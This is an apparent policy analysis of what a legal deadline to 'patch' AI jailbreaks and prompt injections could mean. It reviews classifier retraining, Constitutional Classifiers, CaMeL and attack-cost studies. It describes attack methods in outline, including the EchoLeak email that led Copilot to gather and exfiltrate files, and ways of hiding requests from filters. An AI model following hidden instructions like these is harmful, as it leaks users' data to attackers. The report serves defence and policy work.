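Resilient Cyber broadly welcomes Anthropic's scale but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, US agencies and many companies set deadlines by CVSS base scores. The article cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A strategy based on EPSS could cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. Organisations were supposed to adjust CVSS scores to their own circumstances, but most never did, and Resilient Cyber expects the same to happen with jailbreaks.

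One reply is that people misused CVSS. It measures how bad an attack would be, so we should expect it to predict attacks poorly, and its optional adjustments already cover exploitation and exposure. This reply defends CVSS as a measure of severity, but it also confirms the warning, because a regulator that based deadlines on the CJS level alone would be misusing CJS in the same way.

One advantage of Anthropic's scale over a basic CVSS score is that it includes capability gain, which has no CVSS equivalent. Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak that is impressive but useless to them should score low.

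A jailbreak version of EPSS would be hard to build because EPSS learns from a large public record of numbered flaws and observed attacks, and jailbreaks have no such record. For now, a regulator would have to rely on confirmed exploitation, where it can get the evidence, and on assessors' judgement.

Resilient Cyber also argues that people will find it hard to trust a scale that developers maintain for rating their own failures, and that if every developer and regulator has its own scale, nobody will be able to compare them. The article suggests giving the work to a body with wider membership and considers OWASP's AIVSS the most natural choice. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he isn't neutral, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members. Still, the project includes people from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, which have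 no models to sell. The developers could reply that they know most about their models and that the Forum's shared framework is already better than five private ones. Letting the developers keep writing the scale while somebody else assigns the scores could satisfy both sides.

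## What counts as a fix

An agency that had three days to fix its Langflow server could install the update, and an inspector could check the version number. A developer facing the same deadline for a jailbreak could ban some accounts, block a phrase or retrain a safety classifier, and call any of these a fix. These measures take anywhere from minutes to months, and some barely slow an attacker down.

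### Bans and text filters

The quickest response is to ban the account that used the jailbreak. This doesn't affect honest users unless the developer bans the wrong person, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else. Identity checks would make it harder for the attacker to open a new account, but everyone would lose some privacy.

Blocking known text is nearly as quick. The developer writes a pattern that matches the jailbreak's wording, and ordinary code refuses any request that fits it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such filters add little delay and always treat the same text the same way, but miss anything that depends on context. An attacker may be able to get past them just by rewording the jailbreak.

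### Retraining a classifier on a few examples

A retrained safety classifier can learn to recognise a technique rather than a phrase. In 2024 most researchers were looking for safeguards that would resist every attack, and attackers sometimes broke new safeguards within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each one soon after it appeared, and they tested how much a defence could learn from a handful of examples.

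Peng and colleagues used six known attack strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones, each with a classifier that checked what users typed. For each strategy, they gave the defence as few as one successful jailbreak. They then had a language model write about 1,000 imitations that asked for other harmful things, and trained the defence on these and on harmless requests. They tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on variants it had never seen, such as one that disguised requests with a different code from the original.

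The retrained classifier did best of the five defences compared. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. Text patterns cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the same strategies but did much worse on the variants. Much of the classifier's success came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of all attacks got through, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

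The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, but Peng and colleagues had trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection. The attackers in the experiment also could not study the new defence and try again, as real attackers would. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on this approach alone where a single answer could do great harm. They measured how many examples a defence needs but did not measure how long it takes.

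Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, designed a defence for deployers after working with Transurban, a toll-road company with an AI customer service assistant. Their small classifier flags requests that look unlike anything in its training data, then updates itself to block them. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, and 38 in the slowest case. Afterwards it still had an F1 score of 85% on the kinds of prompt it had originally learned to judge. (F1 is a single score that falls when a classifier misses attacks and also when it blocks harmless requests.)

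A deadline has to be in hours or days, and a more recent system provides those figures. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its commercial safety classifier since April 2026:

1. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and collect at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. AI models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, in five hours.
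3. The system checks the examples and keeps those the current classifier finds hard, plus some easy ones. This takes three hours.
4. The system retrains the classifier in six hours and tests it.

The total is about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second kind of training. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand. Over two months, the system handled 14 of the company's 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language for which the AI models could not write good examples, and staff took over.

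Sangfor also has a numerical standard for a fix, releasing a new classifier only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier one. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a classifier could miss 5% of the attacks, block 5% of the harmless requests and still pass. Ming and colleagues report better results. The original classifier caught most jailbreaks that used role-play, but only because it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. After retraining, it caught slightly more of the jailbreaks and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless requests, so a fix can sometimes reduce false positives.

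People who work for or with Sangfor reported these figures, and the 16 hours exclude both the time before anyone notices the threat and the review before release. The system also handles only single exchanges, so it would not catch an attacker who splits a project across several sessions. Sangfor could save some time by letting the system confirm threats itself, but the company keeps a person at that step because attackers could otherwise send misleading traffic to corrupt the classifier's training. A very short deadline would pressure developers to drop such checks.

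Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the same threats. It never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the requests were in ordinary language and didn't look unusual.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The list might allow high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model writes training examples from the list, and other steps translate, reword and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. To deal with a new threat, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

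Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype that had one classifier reading the user's input and another reading the model's output. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attacker appeared to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Engineers can fix an error like that as they would any other software bug.

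The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of the traffic on Claude.ai and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These increases were tolerable, but the evidence that it could resist human attackers was weaker than the prototype's.

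Further testing by Anthropic revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the old design with three newer ones whose classifiers read each answer together with the question. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

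| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

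The final design uses much less compute than earlier ones because the probe, which reads the model's internal calculations, sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The evidence that it is also the most secure is weaker, since one discovery in 198,000 attempts is not clearly better than two in 226,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

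These low refusal rates apply to classifiers that cover a narrow subject. When Fable 5 was released in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with expert advice, retraining the classifier and checking it. The new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, but still blocked professional work in virology and toxicology. A developer can probably block a whole subject within a short deadline, but may need weeks more to let the harmless questions through again.

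### Removing a tool or redesigning the product

A deployer can often limit the damage from a prompt injection without changing the model. For example, it can turn off a recruiting assistant's permission to send email, which may only require a settings change. But an attacker can still misuse the assistant's remaining tools, and the recruiter has to send emails herself.

The loss of usefulness can be much greater for an agent that depends on its tools. *ActGuard* (2026) tested a filter that takes tools away from an agent. The attack success rate fell from 51% to 6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 35% to 5%.

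A more ambitious response is to redesign the product so that outside text cannot give orders. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. Suppose the recruiter asks for a list of the day's best applicants by email:

1. The first model sees only her request and writes a plan: open the applications, score them, and email the list to her.
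2. The second model reads the applications and returns the scores. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before using a tool. If an email address came from an applicant's CV, for example, the code can refuse to send the other applications there.

An instruction hidden in a CV can't add a step, because the first model never reads the CV. This is the closest equivalent to the patch for SQL injection, which also keeps commands separate from data. Text in a CV could still lead the second model to give its author a high score. It also doesn't help against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose request CaMeL trusts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses another gap, injections that spread when one agent passes data to another.

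Researchers first tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests described in *AgentDojo* (2024). It stopped nearly all the attacks and, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Later tests, with other models or tasks, found it just as secure but much less useful:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Running cost |
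|---|---|---|---|
| *CapLite* (2026), 15 small models | 20 of 13,935 | About 27%, under attack | 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 with no defence |
| *DefenseComposer* (2026) | Not compared here | 30%, with no attack | 4.86 times the tokens used with no defence |
| *ActGuard* | None | None, under attack | 212 seconds per task, against 54 with no defence |

CaMeL was perfectly secure in the last test, but it made the agent less useful because the first model has to plan the whole task without seeing any of the material. When an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, the plan must allow for everything that might appear there. In a test in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), this increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning, which is plausible because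 the *CapLite* test used small models.

Less strict defences let an agent complete more of its tasks. In the *DefenseComposer* test, an agent protected by a combination of two simpler measures completed 77.5% of tasks, and the measures let through 0.4% of attacks. In the *CapLite* test, agents with three looser defences completed 35% to 41% of tasks under attack, but each defence let through 214 to 676 attacks.

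A deployer could also adopt part of CaMeL and get little from it. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a simplified version that kept the main principle produced no clear reduction in successful attacks. A regulator should therefore ask for test results rather than accept the name of a design. Rebuilding an agent this way would also be hard in three days, so the deployer would probably have to switch off a tool in the meantime.

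### Retraining or withdrawing the model

The developer can also retrain the model itself to refuse the new jailbreak, which could protect it wherever it runs, including in products with no classifier. But retraining is expensive, and the developer has to check that the new version hasn't lost other abilities or become vulnerable again to old attacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cycle in which developers keep patching and attackers keep finding new techniques. It also warns that repeated patching can make a model refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

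*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a smaller fix for use between major releases. The developer trains a short prefix, with 0.003% as many parameters as the model, and attaches it to the start of every input to steer the model towards safer answers. In experiments, the prefix reduced toxic, biased and harmful output, but it hasn't yet been tested against attackers who adapt to it. It is intended to supplement full retraining.

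Withdrawing a hosted model is a quick and certain way to stop a jailbreak. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived, which stopped the jailbreak but left everyone without the model until 1 July. A developer can limit the disruption to users by withdrawing only one feature or subject, as Anthropic in effect did with biology. Attackers can still turn to another company's model.

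### A fix that someone can measure

Most of these responses are only mitigations. If remediation meant removing the cause, a developer could hardly ever remediate a jailbreak except by withdrawing the model. A workable deadline would have to define remediation as passing a test that both sides know in advance. The experiments suggest five things to measure:

- **The reported technique.** The tester should try it on many harmful requests, since a developer could easily block only the one in the report.
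- **Unseen variants.** Someone other than the developer should write these, and the developer should not train on them before the test.
- **Repeated attempts.** The result should show how an attacker would do after 100 tries as well as after one.
- **False positives.** The tester should measure these in ordinary traffic and also among harmless requests that resemble the attack.
- **Earlier fixes.** The new safeguard should still block the jailbreaks that the old one blocked.

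The tester must also define success. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half as many marks for detail as an unguarded model's answer. With a lower threshold, the same safeguard would have appeared to fail more often.

Repeated attempts matter because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

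*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With a 1% success rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so about 63% of attackers who try 100 times will succeed at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | Succeed within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly all |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

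The best defence in Peng and colleagues' experiment let through 1.3% of attacks. On the same assumption, 73% of attackers who tried 100 times would get past it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that rate doesn't by itself show that a persistent attacker would fail.

Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating that text is useless. An attacker who learns from his failures will do better than the table shows. Bans also limit the number of attempts. If a developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has only a 10% chance per account. With ten accounts, his chance is back to 63%.

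Low success rates take a lot of testing to confirm. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.05%, about 6,000 attempts must all fail. But a test that allows no successes would be harsh on developers. A safeguard with a true rate of 0.02%, well within that limit, would let through at least one of 6,000 attempts about 70% of the time. A larger test that tolerated a few successes would be fairer.

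Software can run thousands of attempts within a three-day deadline, but skilled people take longer. The one serious jailbreak that attackers found in Anthropic's latest design took 30 hours of work, and a quick test would probably have missed it. A regulator could accept an automated test by the deadline and have people continue testing afterwards.

The limit on false positives should apply to the total from all fixes as well as to each fix, because small increases add up. Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. A hurried fix that raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.15%, blocks another 10,000 harmless requests a day. If the developer makes 20 such fixes in a year, the rate rises by two percentage points and the classifier blocks an extra 200,000 harmless requests a day.

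An average can also hide a large effect on one group of users. If 1% of requests are about biology and the whole increase falls on them, the same tenth of a point means the classifier blocks an extra one in ten biology requests.

### Open-weight models

None of this lets a developer fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer usually doesn't know where the copies are and has no way to delete them.

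Removing a copy's refusals can also take little effort. According to the Frontier Model Forum, training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a small amount of further training may restore it. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is more thorough, but a user can supply it later, and much of it is also useful for medicine or security.

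The developer can still help people who want to run the model safely. It can warn them about the jailbreak and publish an updated classifier or a small patch like the learned prefix. If it offers a service for customising its models, it can screen the data that customers submit. It can also apply what it has learned to its next model before release.

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can do much more. It can add classifiers, ban accounts, or stop offering the model. But it has to keep the classifiers up to date. Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download, on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same requests with each of three jailbreak techniques, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

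A deadline could therefore apply to the hosting company, which could take the same test as the developer of a hosted model. No deadline could affect the copies on attackers' own machines, so the only effective safeguards for those copies are those that the developer builds in before release and attackers can't easily remove.

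## Whether jailbreaks and prompt injection can be eliminated

If nobody can patch a jailbreak, a deadline for patching one makes no sense. But people who call AI models unpatchable can mean any of three things:

- No defence stops every attack.
- Blocking one technique leaves its variants working.
- Nothing a developer does makes attacks more expensive.

A deadline would be pointless if developers couldn't make attacks harder to carry out, but it could still require them to stop particular attacks even if they can't stop all of them.

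### Behaviour that training makes rare

The best-known theoretical argument that no defence stops every attack comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one who behaves well and one who behaves badly:

*P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊*

P is the probability that the model gives to each possible text, P₋ is the bad writer's version of it and P₊ is the good writer's. The bad writer's share before anyone types a prompt is α, and safety training makes it very small. But a model continues whatever text it receives, so each sentence that the bad writer would be likelier to produce raises his share. With a long enough prompt, the model behaves almost entirely like him. This many sentences are enough:

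*(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)*

Here β measures how different the two writers are, ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad writer's, and the logarithms are natural. Suppose α is about one in 485 million and β is 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models, and ε is 0.1. About 2.4 sentences from the attacker are then enough. If further training made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, about 3.1 would be enough.

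Other common protections also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer adds a system prompt with instructions to behave well, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer generates several answers and picks the best-behaved one, the length of the attacker's prompt grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, an older chat model, with mild traits such as agreeableness. The model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicted. They couldn't extract the bad writer from a real model, so they trained a badly behaved copy as a substitute. β was about five times higher after safety training than before. They therefore conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

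The theorem doesn't prove that someone can jailbreak a particular hosted service. It assumes that the model still contains a distinct component that behaves badly whatever the prompt. That is plausible for current models, because safety training usually leaves the underlying ability in place. But no prompt can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't have. The theorem also covers only the model, not a classifier that reads its replies and blocks them. And an attacker has to find the right prompt before the developer bans him. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could, in theory, protect a well-trained model.

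### Requests that a filter can't read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a filter outside the model could stop harmful requests that the model's training doesn't. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a form of encryption that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. A large model can open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster can't do enough computing to open it, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

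Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that read the model's answers. It holds even if the filter does more computing than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. Working ransomware is easier for a classifier to detect.

Both proofs construct a special model for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one in their main result may behave in a contrived way. The proofs therefore show that no filtering method is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but not how well filters work for Claude or Gemini. The proof about prompts also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model and has no access to its internal calculations. A developer could use a stronger filter, or a probe that reads those calculations.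 Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would also need to be made safe.

They also point out that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Such attacks are a good reason to keep testing filters, but they don't show how often filters will fail.

Tests on real systems are more informative, and they support the same conclusion. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported a 100% jailbreak success rate across all the systems tested. Published defences that do well in their designers' own tests often fail against attackers who study them and adapt.

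So probably no defence for current models stops every attack. But nobody can promise that ordinary software such as Langflow has no flaws left, either. CISA tells agencies to fix one numbered flaw by a set date, and doesn't ask anyone to promise that no others remain.

### Why prompt injection has no cure like SQL injection's

A parameterised query fixes a SQL injection flaw completely. The database interprets the command before it takes in the visitor's text, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording that text.

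A language model can't separate the two steps, because the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV reach it as one text. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or run a classifier that looks for injections. In his analysis for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They make a prompt injection less likely to work, but they don't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

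The distinction is also hard to teach because users often want a model to act on what it reads. If the recruiter asks her assistant to handle the requests in her manager's email, it should follow instructions that would be an attack if they appeared in a CV.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for him. Programmers can normally fix this kind of flaw, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

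OpenAI's own results are consistent with his view. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% for resisting indirect prompt injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one in 10,000 direct attempts and one in 35 indirect injections succeeded.

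Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also helped to write a study of a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. They succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers measure different things, so it is hard to tell from their reports who is making progress. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published results for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

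A product can be designed to prevent attacks even if the model inside it remains vulnerable. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for teams of agents blocked every attack in one set of tests. In another set, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards for each agent.

### Variants of a blocked technique

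Whether a variant still works depends largely on how the developer blocked the original. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Its researchers rarely copied a published prompt exactly, because they expected developers to have already blocked the well-known wordings. The adapted ideas still worked on some models. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, which is too many for a developer to block one at a time.

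However, none of the 1,500 combinations that FAR.AI tried worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be very unlikely if each variant needed its own fix. Results for Grok were mixed. Ten combinations designed by an expert had worked reliably for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none did on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects tested, about as many or more worked as before, so the developer had apparently strengthened the defenses for biological weapons without improving the rest.

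Other evidence suggests that broad fixes work. The classifier that Peng and colleagues retrained on a few examples stopped most variants that were not in its training data. Gleave and his co-author, who criticize how developers handle reports, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

Prompt injection may be harder to contain. In the Gray Swan contest, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

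The claim about variants holds for narrow fixes, such as blocking a phrase, but much less well for a classifier that has learned the technique.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also tested directly whether developers can make attacks harder to carry out. It ran the same attacks on four leading models, with 360 harmful requests divided evenly among five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Software picked 1,000 combinations of building blocks at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

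The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and then on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
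|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These costs are the fees for using the models, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24. The full paper gives a more elaborate estimate of $206, which includes confirming that the jailbreak is reliable. It also gives an estimate of $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap first test. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers changed their assumptions.

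The launch post also overstates one result. It says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject, but the paper records no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biological weapons.

FAR.AI calculated the $14,000 price from the number of combinations it had tried without success, rather than measuring it, so a longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence.

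FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which software keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the model's replies. These were too expensive to run on this scale, but they can be the most effective attacks against strong defences. After discussing the UK AI Security Institute's attacks of this kind on GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent concludes that advanced models remain vulnerable to them, although the public evidence doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could do the same.

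Even so, the same attacks cost at least 50 times as much to develop against the two strongest models as against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI attributes to more than a year of work on layered defences. Developers can therefore make at least the common attacks more expensive. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't count on safeguards improving just because the models do. Gleave was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the leaderboard.

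Jailbreaks used to make a model's answers worse, which was a drawback for attackers, but FAR.AI cites recent research which found that this effect disappears as models become more capable. Moreover, making one company's model expensive to jailbreak gives the public limited protection if another company's model can be jailbroken for $58.

FAR.AI's prices also don't reflect the burden on honest users. Blocking nearly all biology questions, as Fable 5's safeguards did at first, makes it easier to resist jailbreaks on that subject. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything.

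### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has tested models released since FAR.AI's study, using attacks collected in public contests, including adaptive ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model, all tested in November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
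| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in an earlier OpenAI model, which is compatible with these rates because one success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

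The range was wider in a contest that Gray Swan held in late November. Participants broke all 24 models, succeeding in 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and in 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

Skill matters too. In another set of contest results on the site, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke a model, although together they did so about 157,000 times, or in 2.8% of all attempts. In an earlier contest, in spring 2025, about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The two figures don't show a trend, because the contests involved different models.

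### What "patched" could mean in a deadline

A deadline can't sensibly require a developer to block all jailbreaks, though officials have reportedly demanded this. The only sure ways to comply would be to withdraw the model or make it refuse nearly everything.

A deadline could require the developer to reduce the attack success rate of the exploited technique and its close variants to below a stated limit. Evidence from retrained classifiers suggests that developers can often do this.

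A regulator could also require safeguards that make jailbreaks hard to find. FAR.AI has proposed one such requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on publicly described defences that several developers already use, so a developer that falls short can't argue that no one knows how to meet it. A model that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks or to techniques that aren't on the list.

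This floor would work better as a continuing duty than as a target to reach within days of an attack. If the strongest safeguards took more than a year to build, the developer of a model in Grok 4.5's position is unlikely to match them in two weeks, though it might well manage to block one exploited technique in that time. In both cases the regulator would first have to choose a test. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

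A deadline for fixing prompt injection should apply to the product rather than the model, because a deployer can change the product's tool permissions within days and an inspector can check them. Nobody yet knows how to build a model that never obeys a hidden instruction, so no deadline could require one.

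## How fast developers respond to reports now

A legal deadline would change little if developers already fixed serious jailbreaks within days of hearing about them, but outsiders can seldom check whether they do. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) blame the confidentiality agreements that researchers have to sign. The evidence is therefore limited to a few cases in which a finder or a company has published dates.

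| Flaw | Reported | Acknowledged | Mitigated | Made public | Who confirmed the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: two techniques that worked on several chatbots | 6 March 2025 | By some developers | By some developers, before publication | April 2025 | The developers themselves |
| Jailbreak: a universal technique reported to xAI | October 2025 | Automated reply only | No word from xAI | August 2026, without the technique | Nobody |
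| Jailbreak: Amazon's technique for Claude Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | June 2026 | Model suspended 12 June, new classifier by 30 June | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Prompt injection: EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Yes | First attempt in April 2025, complete by 11 June | 11 June 2025 | Microsoft |
| Prompt injection: Devin, a coding agent | 6 April 2025 | Within days | No word from the company | 7 August 2025 | Nobody |
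| Prompt injection: GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | 29 June 2025 | Yes | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | Microsoft |
| Prompt injection: Windsurf, a coding tool | 1 August 2025 | No reply | No word from the company | 17 October 2025 | Nobody |
| Prompt injection: Reprompt, in Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | Yes | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | Microsoft |
| Prompt injection: CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal | December 2025 | Yes | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Microsoft |

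In the three cases where nobody has confirmed a fix, the company may have made one without telling the finder.

This is a poor sample because finders choose what to publish, and they probably prefer flaws that are striking or that a company has ignored. Four of the six prompt injections were also in products from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so they are better evidence about Microsoft than about the industry.

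There is also little sign that attackers were using these flaws. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record of the GitHub Copilot flaw, lists no exploitation either. Companies might move faster against criminals than against a researcher's demonstration, and Project Zero's shorter deadline for exploited flaws shows that it expects them to.

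### Prompt injection in products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. It had a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot read the email in the background, followed the instructions, gathered sensitive data from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. The victim did not have to click on anything.

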